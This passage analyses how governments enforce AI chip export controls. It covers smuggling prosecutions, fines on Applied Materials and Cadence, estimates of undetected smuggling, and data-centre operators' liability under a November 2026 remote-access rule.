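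In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee, over servers containing Nvidia's B300, a chip the United States does not allow China to buy. The case is unusual because officials published how many servers got through and how many did not. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China and 56 stayed in Taiwan after a failed attempt to export them. Officials seized those 56 at the border, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026), so they stopped 43% of the servers in the scheme.

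The smugglers probably made money despite the seizure. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* (2026) reports that prosecutors estimate the profit on the 74 delivered servers at more than $21.2 million, or about $286,000 each. If the smugglers had paid for the other 56 and lost them completely, the scheme would still have made a profit as long as each server cost them less than about $379,000.

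The defendants face charges under ordinary criminal law. Taipei Times (2026) lists charges of breach of trust and document forgery against eight of the nine, and AP reports that prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence for four of them. The conspiracy charge under US export law in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years in prison.

Singapore has taken a similar approach. In February 2025 its authorities charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The transactions were worth about $390 million, and the servers had gone on to Malaysia. Fraud charges let a government act against smugglers without enforcing another country's export rules. However, prosecutors have to show that somebody deceived the supplier or an employer, which would be difficult if everyone in the chain knew where the chips were going.

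### Estimates of total smuggling

The best-known recent estimate of total smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because so little smuggling can be observed directly, and they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

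The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people in the trade. It reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. This figure is a minimum for that period, not an estimate of the total.

The announced US seizures are small compared with either figure. The Gatekeeper chips cost about $23,000 each, so $50 million would be at most about 2,200 chips, if none of it were cash. The 130 chips that officials may have stopped in the Florida case would bring the total to about 2,300. That would be 23% of the lowest estimate for 2024, but only 1.6% of the median and less than 1% of 300,000. Most of these seizures took place in 2025, so the comparison gives only a rough order of magnitude.

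The Super Micro allegations make the 23% figure hard to believe for 2025. If at least $510 million of servers reached China that spring, smugglers shipped or tried to ship at least about $561 million, including the roughly $51 million that officials seized. The announced seizures would then be no more than about 9% of the total, or less than 5% if the Financial Times' figure is right. Officials may have made other seizures without announcing them, but those would have to be several times larger than the known ones to change this conclusion.

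### Why court cases cannot give a detection rate

In the Taiwanese case, officials stopped 43% of the servers in a scheme they had found. That would be the true rate if there were no other groups, but if nine others had each moved the same number of servers, 130, without being noticed, the rate would be about 4%. The court record would look the same either way. Lennart Heim told The Wire China that the Gatekeeper case raised this question: "how many more like them are there?"

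An increase in prosecutions is equally hard to interpret, since it could mean that smuggling has grown or that investigators have become better at finding it. Charges also lag behind shipments. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most export investigations take years to develop. The cases that prosecutors announced in 2026 therefore mainly reflect smuggling from 2023 to 2025 and provide very little evidence of whether the November 2026 rules are working.

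The published values also measure different things. Gatekeeper's $160 million combines completed exports with attempts, whereas the Super Micro figure of $2.5 billion counts purchases. Some attempts also fail before there is anything to seize. Gerut describes a separate case in which the seller's own checks stopped an alleged order for $170 million of servers. The money that BIS collects doesn't show how many chips it stopped either. Gerut reports that BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China, but most of that came from settlements with companies that sold chipmaking equipment or design technology.

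How much smuggling is caught also depends on whether "caught" refers to the chips, the scheme or the people. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors charged four people over an alleged scheme but have announced no recovered servers. In Taiwan, officials recovered many of the servers and charged nine people. A government that wants to keep computing power away from a rival should care most about the share of chips it stops. For deterrence, the chance of punishment matters more, and charges do not guarantee punishment. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five US cases at the start of December 2026, and in one of those cases a court had excluded key evidence.

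Governments could estimate the number of undetected schemes with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose BIS investigators find 20 smuggling schemes in a year and chip sellers independently find 15. If three schemes appear on both lists, the investigators found three of the sellers' 15, or 20%. That suggests that their 20 schemes were also about 20% of the total, or about 100 schemes. This estimate depends on the two searches being independent, but careless smugglers would be more likely to appear on both lists and skilled ones on neither, so the true total would probably be higher than 100.

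### Is enforcement working?

On the more favourable reading, officials are breaking up smuggling networks before they grow. BIS intercepted Hsu's second deal about three months after his first shipment left, and in Florida officials stopped the more powerful chips after 400 older ones had got through. Arrests can also lead to further cases, and both Hsu and Sun have agreed to help prosecutors. Liaw's indictment may have the widest effect, because senior staff at large suppliers could previously have seen smuggling as a risk only for small dealers. In its statement to The Wire China, Nvidia argued that trying to assemble data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

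Heim partly agreed with Nvidia. He thought schemes like Gatekeeper were unlikely to supply the hundreds of thousands of chips that leading developers need, but that they could supply research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes the military point, saying China has more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces.

Heim's reassurance depends on the size of the scheme. Gatekeeper involved about 7,000 chips. At $30,000 per H100, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 83,000, although much of the money would have gone to newer chips and other server parts. Prosecutors have not shown that one buyer received all the servers, but if even half went to a single developer, it could have built a cluster large enough to train a powerful model.

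The record therefore better supports the less favourable reading, that a great deal got through before officials acted. The known interceptions were in the two smaller US schemes and in Taiwan. In the two largest US cases, officials have announced no recovered hardware, and charges came years after the alleged schemes began. Prosecutors also say that the Super Micro scheme became "more brazen over time", which suggests that the defendants did not fear being caught. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Gatekeeper shows that officials can act quickly when they have good information. But there is little public evidence so far that they usually act quickly against large shipments.

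Changes in policy also affect how much a seizure achieves. The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Hsu's exports were still crimes, because he had no licence. But seizing an H200 achieves less if the Chinese buyer can legally get another, whereas seizing a B300 still denies China a chip it cannot legally buy.

Heim told The Wire China that eliminating smuggling completely would not be cost-effective. A more realistic aim would be to make large schemes fail early, and encouraging tips may be a fairly cheap way to do more of that. The New Jersey seizure began with a tip from somebody who, Grunewald said, reported the chips "out of the goodness of their heart". Grunewald supports a bill in Congress that would encourage such reports, and says that BIS should ideally be able to pay informants a share of the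 resulting penalty. A 10% share of a $20 million fine would be $2 million, which could be more than a smuggler was paying a warehouse manager or freight clerk.

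## Whether fines change what companies do

The criminal cases over AI chips have mostly involved smugglers and intermediaries, while BIS's largest fines have fallen on established companies. Fines should deter these companies most, because they can pay and have future exports to protect. The main recent examples are the penalties against Applied Materials, Cadence and Exyte. These cases concerned chipmaking equipment, chip-design products and transfers to companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that exporters generally may not supply without a licence. None involved AI chips in data centres, so they are only indirect evidence about companies that sell AI chips.

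### Applied Materials

Applied Materials, a Californian company, makes machines for chip factories, including ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company sent or tried to send $126 million of ion implanters to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without a licence between November 2020 and July 2022. BIS had told the company in September 2020 that it needed a licence for such sales, and added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

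The company applied for licences but moved the last stages of production to South Korea while it waited. Workers in Massachusetts partly built each machine and shipped it with the remaining parts to a Korean subsidiary, which finished it and sent it to China. The company's trade staff believed that this made the machines foreign under "substantial transformation", a customs law test that does not appear in the EAR. Applied's computer system blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block whenever a machine passed their checklist.

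Applied Materials had an export compliance programme and had sought more than 1,100 licences over the years. It also had a strong commercial reason to prefer its own reading of the law, because it expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in revenue if it stopped selling ion implanters to SMIC, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere.

BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) names the agency's Boston office and Homeland Security Investigations as the investigators but does not explain what alerted them. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) notes that the company had disclosed grand jury subpoenas and that the Justice Department closed its inquiry without action. BIS set the fine at the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions. It also required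 two internal audits and imposed a three-year denial order, suspended on condition that the company paid the fine and completed the audits. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company.

The fine was about 1% of Applied's revenue in fiscal 2022, and certainly more than the company could have earned on the machines. But the maximum fine depends on the value of the unlawful sales, and Applied was trying to keep a customer worth much more than those sales. Even if Applied had been certain of paying the maximum, the fine would have been only about a quarter of what it feared losing each year, though not all of that was profit. The denial order is the greater threat, because about 90% of the company's revenue came from abroad.

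### Cadence

Cadence Design Systems sells software and hardware for designing chips. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, the company's Chinese subsidiary supplied $45 million of these products between 2015 and 2020 to "Central South CAD Center", an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers that the agency linked to nuclear weapons work.

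Cadence had clear warning signs about the customer. The customer's recorded address did not exist but closely resembled one on the university's campus, where technicians installed Cadence's equipment. In April 2020 a credit manager remarked that there was "literally nothing about them in English", but Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of products. Staff in China also concealed the customer's identity from the company's compliance officers, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Some people involved in the sales earned commissions.

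Cadence's American lawyers discovered the connection in September 2020 through more thorough checks, which they had introduced after BIS changed its rules on military users. They stopped the sales, but the company then let Phytium, a chip designer closely linked to the same customer, take over the contracts. Cadence did not voluntarily disclose the violations to the Justice Department.

In July 2025 BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million on Cadence, which also agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, divides the criminal penalty into a fine of about $72 million and a forfeiture of about $45 million, the value of the exports. The fine was 20% below the maximum because Cadence had partly cooperated. Each agency credited payments made to the other, so Cadence owed just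 over $140 million in total. It was also put on probation and had to carry out two audits. According to figures from Kharon, a risk-intelligence company, $140 million was about 3% of Cadence's 2024 revenue, or a quarter of its revenue from China that year.

The Cadence case supports combining rules with penalties. Cadence faced possible fines for five years without finding out who its customer was, and found out after a new rule gave its lawyers a reason to look. Licence keys added a technical barrier. Huawei, SMIC and a Russian chipmaker downloaded Cadence software after BIS had listed them, but could not use most of it because Cadence did not issue the keys. Renewable licences for AI chips would work on the same principle.

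### Exyte and the smaller fines

In January 2026, Exyte, a European company, agreed to pay $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items within China to a factory on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes the transfers without naming the company. The case resembles the diversion of AI chips more closely than the other two do, because the goods had already left the seller's country when the violation occurred. Neither Morrison Foerster nor Peters, the BIS enforcement chief, explains how the transfers came to light, how BIS chose the sum or whether it imposed anything else.

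Other fines varied widely relative to the value of the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists a $500,000 penalty against the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, which had sent $17.1 million of silicon wafers to a listed Chinese company. The penalty was 3% of the wafers' value, and GlobalFoundries had reported the shipments itself. Haas Automation, a toolmaker, agreed to pay $1.5 million over machine parts worth about $29,000, roughly 51 times their value. The maximum fine for each violation never falls below a fixed amount, so a company that makes many small shipments can owe far more than the goods were worth. A chip seller would struggle to predict its own fine from this record.

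### BIS's yearly totals

BIS puts its civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million. A few cases made up much of the total for fiscal 2025, which ended that September.

| Penalties in fiscal 2025 | Total | Largest case | All other cases |
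|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $108.1 million | Cadence, $95.3 million | $12.8 million |
| Criminal fines | $84.0 million | Cadence, $78.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Forfeitures | $81.5 million | A helicopter fraud, $70.2 million | $11.3 million |

Without Cadence, civil penalties would have been only slightly higher than in 2024. The sums BIS lists for Cadence add up to about $174 million, more than the company had to pay, because the civil figure includes money that BIS credited for payments to the Justice Department. None of the ten companies that BIS fined for export violations that year had exported AI chips.

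The following year's total depended even more on one case. BIS imposed over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, and about 98% of that came from Applied Materials.

The comparison with 2024 also starts from a low base. BIS's largest stand-alone penalty, $300 million against the disk-drive maker Seagate, dates from April 2023. The number of indictments is a better sign of broader enforcement because a single large company distorts it less. Indictments rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, although many export cases concern firearms or aircraft parts.

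### Officials' claims about deterrence

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that too many businesses had once seen export controls "as a cost of doing business", and that this had "changed dramatically". Kessler cited the rise in penalties and a list of cases, including a $36 million settlement with Bosch over microelectronics and automotive software diverted to a listed company. These show what the government did, but they don't show whether companies responded. Kessler's one example of changed behaviour was that several carmakers had dropped foreign technology from their American products. But they did so under a separate rule on connected vehicles and after discussions with BIS, so it is not evidence about export fines.

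Five months earlier, Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, had complained that fines were too low to "create a culture of compliance in companies", and said that violators were increasing diversion to exploit BIS's limited staff. Large companies may have become more careful while smugglers have not, but Peters's complaint was partly about companies, and neither official offered data on how many had improved their checks. Kessler was also asking Congress for a larger budget, and Peters was asking it for higher penalties.

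Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for the same budget by telling a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Mondaq quotes an estimate that they bring in "between 3 and 10 times their cost". If BIS judged agents by the money they bring in, this could distort priorities, because an agent would do better to pursue a company like Applied Materials than a broker with no assets, even if the broker was moving more AI chips.

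### Orders that sellers refuse

The most direct evidence about AI chips is a case in which an order for servers allegedly bound for China failed because of an unnamed company's compliance controls. Prosecutors allege that Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng planned to smuggle the servers through sham buyers in Thailand. Gerut reports that English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for China. After that order failed, the group allegedly tried to buy another 500 servers, but that deal failed too. Authorities arrested Zheng in March 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later. Prosecutors had not brought formal charges when Gerut wrote in May.

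The smugglers allegedly worked hard to deceive compliance staff. They discussed in a group chat how to convince the staff that the servers would stay in Thailand, and they faked documents about the final users. When Kelly drafted a sales pitch that mentioned Chinese buyers, Zheng told him to delete the references. If the allegations are true, the seller's checks stopped a shipment more than two years before anyone was arrested, and prevented the diversion at least as completely as a seizure could have.

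A seller has a good financial reason to run such checks. Suppose it would have made a 10% profit on the order, or $17 million. The maximum civil fine for a sale of that size is $340 million, so a seller that cared only about money should refuse the order if it thought the chance of paying the maximum was above 5%.

It is less clear whether fear of a fine explains this refusal. The refusal came before the Cadence and Applied Materials penalties, so they cannot have caused it. The Seagate fine, issued six months earlier, could have influenced it, but BIS also tightened its chip rules that October, which gave sellers another reason to examine their orders. Sellers also check buyers to guard against fraud and unpaid bills. Cadence's credit staff, for example, had noticed that Central South was strangely hard to trace, but the company treated this as a payment issue.

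Other sellers did not stop similar orders. Morrison Foerster describes ALX Solutions, a California company set up 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it sold. Prosecutors allege that its owners exported advanced chips through Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022 until July 2025, and that payments came from companies other than the declared recipients. Greg Thomas, who runs a firm that monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that the industry's compliance culture had not kept up because "the money is just too good". Thomas's firm would benefit from stricter checks, but the smuggling cases support his point.

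Companies also have to make the threat of a fine matter to their sales staff. Cadence's shareholders bore the cost of its penalty, while staff had earned commissions on the business. The penalty came almost ten years after the first unlawful export, when many of the employees BIS described had left. A company could reduce this problem by withholding commissions until it had verified the buyer. Peters has supported giving BIS longer to bring cases, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*. That would let BIS punish older violations, but a salesperson expecting to change jobs in two years might still ignore the risk.

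### How to tell whether fines deter

BIS could track the share of known violations that companies reported before investigators found them. This is a better measure than the number of reports, which could rise simply because violations had become more common. If the share rose after a large fine while the penalty reduction for self-reporting stayed the same, fear of punishment would be a plausible cause.

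Refused orders are similarly hard to interpret. A server maker that turned away 20 of every 1,000 orders last year and 40 this year might have become more careful, or it might have received twice as many suspicious orders. Investigators could find out which by sending sellers fictitious orders with the same warning signs before and after a major penalty. If sellers refused 10 of 50 test orders before the penalty and 25 of 50 afterwards, their checks would have improved. To rule out a change in the rules as the cause, BIS could compare sellers that have large American assets to sellers it could not easily fine. A new rule should affect both groups, but a fine should affect the first group more.

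Some evidence on repeat offences should arrive soon. Cadence must submit its first audit by March 2027 and Applied Materials by July 2027, with second audits due a year later. But the companies will conduct these audits themselves, and both have an unusually strong reason to comply while BIS is watching. Good results would show that fines, audits and the threat of losing export privileges can work together on companies already caught, but not that they had deterred other companies.

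### Over-compliance and official guidance

Heavy fines can also make companies refuse lawful business. The seller in the earlier example should turn down any sale that carries more than a 5% chance of the maximum fine. If BIS fined the seller over every dishonest buyer, up to 19 in 20 buyers near that threshold would be honest. Doubling the maximum fine, as the bill before Congress would do for large deals, would lower the threshold to 2.5% and raise the honest share to as many as 39 in 40. Refusing honest buyers may be acceptable for an order of 750 servers, because a single diversion could do great harm. It is harder to justify for a start-up that wants ten chips, especially as Morrison Foerster lists being newly formed as a warning sign for banks.

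Unclear rules add to the problem. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test* notes that BIS offered no clear standard for when a product counts as foreign. BIS ruled that machines begun in the United States remain American if the work abroad adds "little or no" foreign content, but a manufacturer using 30% local parts cannot tell from that wording whether it needs a licence. It may give up the sale, or it may apply for a licence it does not need and lengthen the queue for other applicants.

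Exporters also seem to be getting less help with such questions. Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025) described uncertainty in the industry and scepticism towards business officials in the first weeks of Kessler's tenure. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commerce Department was engaging less with industry, on top of the slowdown in official training and outreach. However, BIS's exporter services office responded to 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before. The increase could mean that exporters were getting more individual help, or that more of them were confused.

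Training might have helped at Applied Materials, where staff built a checklist around the wrong legal test, but it would have done little to stop the Cadence employees who disguised their customer. A clear answer from BIS in 2020 would have cost far less than a six-year dispute, but Applied Materials had $1 billion a year at stake and may not have been willing to ask.

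## Whether data-centre operators can be held to the rules

A data-centre operator houses the chips and can control who uses them, whereas an exporter gives them up when it ships them. Operators are also easier to find than smugglers, because they have buildings, staff and electricity bills. Yet as of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any government fining an operator for breaking a compute restriction. Morrison Foerster's January review of the AI chip trade includes no such fine among its enforcement cases. The nearest candidate is Megaspeed, but it is not a defendant in the Justice Department's December indictment. There is therefore no direct evidence of how operators respond to penalties, only the rules and the record of similar restrictions.

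### What operators are liable for now

Some operators, such as cloud companies, own chips and rent out computing power. Others, called colocation providers, rent out space, electricity and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, a law firm's guide that predates the November 2026 rule, warns that colocation providers may have wrongly assumed that export controls did not concern them. US controls apply to a chip for as long as it exists, wherever it is, and foreign companies can violate them too.

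The EAR's ban on dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation covers buying, storing and using them as well as selling them. Suppose a dealer brings 1,000 H100s into a country without the required licence, and a local operator buys them for $30 million. The dealer is liable whatever it knew, and the operator is liable if it knew the licence was missing, even though the chips had already left the United States when it bought them. The operator's maximum civil fine would be $60 million, twice the price.

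Much therefore depends on what counts as knowledge. The EAR's broad definition is relatively untested in export enforcement, according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026), although regulators have long used similar standards in sanctions and foreign bribery cases. An operator can't be sure which warning signs BIS would expect it to have noticed. A customer's written promise is unlikely to be enough if other facts suggest diversion.

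Greenberg Traurig advises operators to collect details of the export licence or exemption, the information the exporter filed with the US government, and certificates of compliance from everyone who handled the chips. If a middleman fails to supply these documents, the operator may still be liable for ignoring their absence.

An operator that discovers a violation after installing the chips could commit another by continuing to run them or by selling them, because it now knows about the first. It can report the violation and ask BIS for permission to keep using the chips, but it may lose rent while it waits.

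BIS has avoided forcing that choice on operators in general. Its May 2026 guidance restated that Chinese-headquartered companies need licences for chips anywhere outside the United States, but added that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using, storing or servicing chips as a result. This concession applies "until further notice" and only to operators that otherwise comply with the EAR. It protects their lawful customers from a sudden shutdown, but it also suggests that BIS is reluctant to take working data centres offline, which weakens its threat against operators who are slow to check their chips.

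### How the November 2026 rule works

Until November 2026, the largest gap in operators' liability was the rental of computing power. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule, section 744.24 of the EAR, closes part of this gap. It requires a licence if the party transferring the chips knows that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5, including their foreign subsidiaries. It also covers controlled chips inside foreign-made servers. Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot use the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content.

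#### The threshold

An amount is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. With the H100's score of 15,832, the limit in chips is

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758*

This rule requires a licence for 758 H100s, which provide 12,000,656 TPP, but not for 757, which provide 11,984,824. Either quantity would cost about $23 million. The allowance covers fewer chips if they are faster. B200s provide roughly 36,000 TPP each, so 334 of them would exceed it.

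The threshold limits the rate of computing, not the total. A Chinese company running 757 rented H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate would need almost 13 months to complete 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That would seriously handicap a developer competing with companies that own tens of thousands of chips. But the company would still have plenty of computing power to train smaller models or run a finished one.

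Whether an operator exceeds the limit also depends on whether its customers' use is counted together or separately. The introduction to the rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to supplying "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". An operator with 20 unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 700 H100s, would be far over the limit if their use were combined, but under it if each customer were counted separately. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues for companies to raise with BIS.

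#### Linked data centres

Linked sites count together, so an operator with 400 H100s for Chinese customers in each of two linked buildings needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

Operators are harder to hold liable when a customer rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators and connects the chips with its own software. Training methods that exchange updates infrequently have made this more practical. No operator would see more than a quarter of the cluster, so possibly none would know enough to be liable.

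#### Changes of use after purchase

The rule also applies when an operator switches chips it already has to a restricted use. Suppose an Indian company buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a year later agrees to rent half of them to a Chinese developer. Those 1,000 chips provide about 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence before the service begins. The seller has done nothing wrong if it did not know about the later plan.

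The fine in such a case is hard to predict, because the civil maximum depends on the value of the transaction and the operator has sold nothing. When that value is unclear, BIS's penalty guidelines let it consider the market value of the goods or the economic benefit to the violator. The 1,000 chips are worth about $30 million, which would allow a fine of up to about $60 million. If BIS instead used six months' rent at $2 per chip per hour, the value would be about $8.8 million and the maximum fine about $17.5 million.

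#### Existing services

The 90-day period for operators that already supplied Chinese customers above the threshold ends on 17 February 2027. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" for those that continue without a licence. It also says it will consider placing foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, or temporarily prohibiting exports to them.

Losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips could put an operator out of business if it planned to replace $300 million of chips within two years. An operator whose lease ends in 2029, when its chips will also reach the end of their useful life, could decide to collect the rent and accept the restriction.

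#### Recommender systems

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems because BIS does not think they pose the same security threat as advanced general models. The exemption covers a large and mostly harmless business, but a customer can easily switch the same chips from training a recommender to training a language model. To rely on the exemption, an operator needs to know roughly what its customer is running, as well as who the customer is. A social media company that also develops language models, such as ByteDance, would be especially hard to check.

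#### Prior approval backed by later sanctions

The rule applies proactive and reactive enforcement to the same company. An operator planning a large contract with a Chinese customer must first apply to BIS, which considers applications case by case. If it goes ahead without applying, it risks a civil fine, prosecution if it acted wilfully, and the loss of future supplies. These penalties give the operator a reason to apply, and BIS learns from the application about a customer it might otherwise never have discovered.

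This arrangement works well for large cloud companies, which expect to buy chips every year, already keep customer records, and would lose only one contract by refusing a customer. It works much less well for a company set up to serve a single Chinese tenant, because refusing that tenant would leave it with no business to protect.

### Legal objections to the rule

Operators' strongest complaint is about penalties for past service. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects as "significant but contestable". An operator that signed a five-year lease in 2024 could say it relied on BIS's published opinions. Penalising it for service before November 2026 would therefore be hard to justify, unless the chips had reached it illegally. The objection is weaker for service after the 90 days, since agencies can change their interpretation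 and operators have had notice.

A broader objection is that Congress gave BIS power over goods, software and technology, but not over computing services. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly extend export controls to remote access that poses a serious security or foreign policy risk. Opponents of the rule can argue that the House would not have needed such a bill if BIS already had the power. BIS can answer that the rule controls the end use of a physical chip, as export rules have long done, and that a bill can clarify an existing power. This answer is convincing when an American company exports the chips, but more open to challenge when a foreign operator already has them and merely changes tenants.

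Operators may struggle to get a court to consider either argument. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual rulemaking procedures and from the usual form of judicial review. An operator might have to wait until BIS tried to penalise it, or bring a narrower claim that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule has been in force since publication.

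Even if the US government won a fine against a foreign operator in an American court, it might not be able to collect it. The operator may have no American assets, and courts generally do not enforce another country's penalties. In practice, American leverage over such a company comes mainly from its need for more chips, and lasts only while Chinese or other suppliers cannot meet that need.

### Chips on American soil

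The rule applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers abroad, so a Chinese company can still rent chips that stay in Virginia. About 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes through data centres in the United States, according to a Center for Technology and Statecraft report described in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). The report estimates that ByteDance accounts for most of that access and will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026.

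The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000 chips. But even 10,000 B200s would provide 30 times the compute that would require a licence abroad. Some of the chips may serve TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9%, and so may not help Chinese AI developers.

The licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies applies only outside the United States, so their American subsidiaries can buy chips domestically without an export licence. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. The export rules would apply if the chips were shipped abroad, but BIS would have to find out about the shipment to enforce them.

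This gap is odd from an enforcement perspective, because American operators are the easiest for the US government to inspect, sue, fine and monitor. Rogelberg cites an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, which suggested that Chinese companies prefer other countries because American agencies can collect more intelligence at home. If the November rule pushes some customers from Malaysia to Virginia, the US government may learn more about what those customers do.

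But watching a customer does not stop it from training a model. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, and called remote access a "feature" of the previous policy. If he is right that there is little difference, a policy that denies a Chinese developer 758 chips in Jakarta but permits 60,000 in Virginia is hard to defend on security grounds. Tan (2026) had argued in May, in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, that the United States would eventually have to restrict cloud access if it was intent on restricting China's access to frontier AI.

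In January 2024 BIS proposed a lighter approach, under which American providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. It had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later. The rule would have given officials more information without cutting off every foreign customer.

### Penalties in California and the European Union

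California nearly imposed duties on operators directly. SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The duties would have applied to operators of computing clusters, which the bill defined as sets of machines with fast connections that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That takes about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rate, or twice as many at 16 bits, so only enormous facilities would have been covered.

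The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, generally one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to:

- identify the customer, its source of payment and its business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- record the internet addresses and times of access
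- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

These rules were about preparation, so an operator could break them even if its customer did nothing dangerous. The attorney general would not have had to wait for an accident before enforcing them.

| Law | Who can be fined | Maximum fine | Status |
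|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | Anyone who violates them, including an operator | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value per violation, whichever is greater | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | Operators that fail to carry out the duties above | $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, and $10 million in total for related violations | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater | In force |

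The fines in SB 1047 were small for companies of this size. The chips in a covered cluster would cost at least $1.5 billion, while the fine for a first violation was less than the price of two H100s. Even a $10 million fine would be under 1% of that cost. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order compliance, which might have worried an operator more. Newsom's main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their use, so his veto did not specifically reject checks on cloud customers.

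The EU's AI Act allows much larger penalties. A model provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. But the provider is the company that develops the model or puts it on the market under its own name. A data-centre operator that only rents out chips for the training isn't liable for these fines, even if the training passes 10²⁵ operations. Google, for example, could be fined for its own models, but not for failing to ask what a cloud customer was training.

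The EU can manage without duties on operators because it controls access to a valuable market. A developer that wants European customers has to satisfy the European Commission, which can fine the developer and restrict or withdraw its model. These powers do little to stop a developer that never intends to sell in Europe, such as a military laboratory. The operator would be a better target in that case because it can withhold the computing power.

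### How cloud companies can enforce limits themselves

A cloud company can act against a customer without going to court. Before opening an account, it can verify the customer's identity, owners and source of payment. It can then limit how many chips the customer may rent until it completes further checks. A limit of 100 H100s for new accounts, for example, would stop an unknown company from starting a large training run on its first day.

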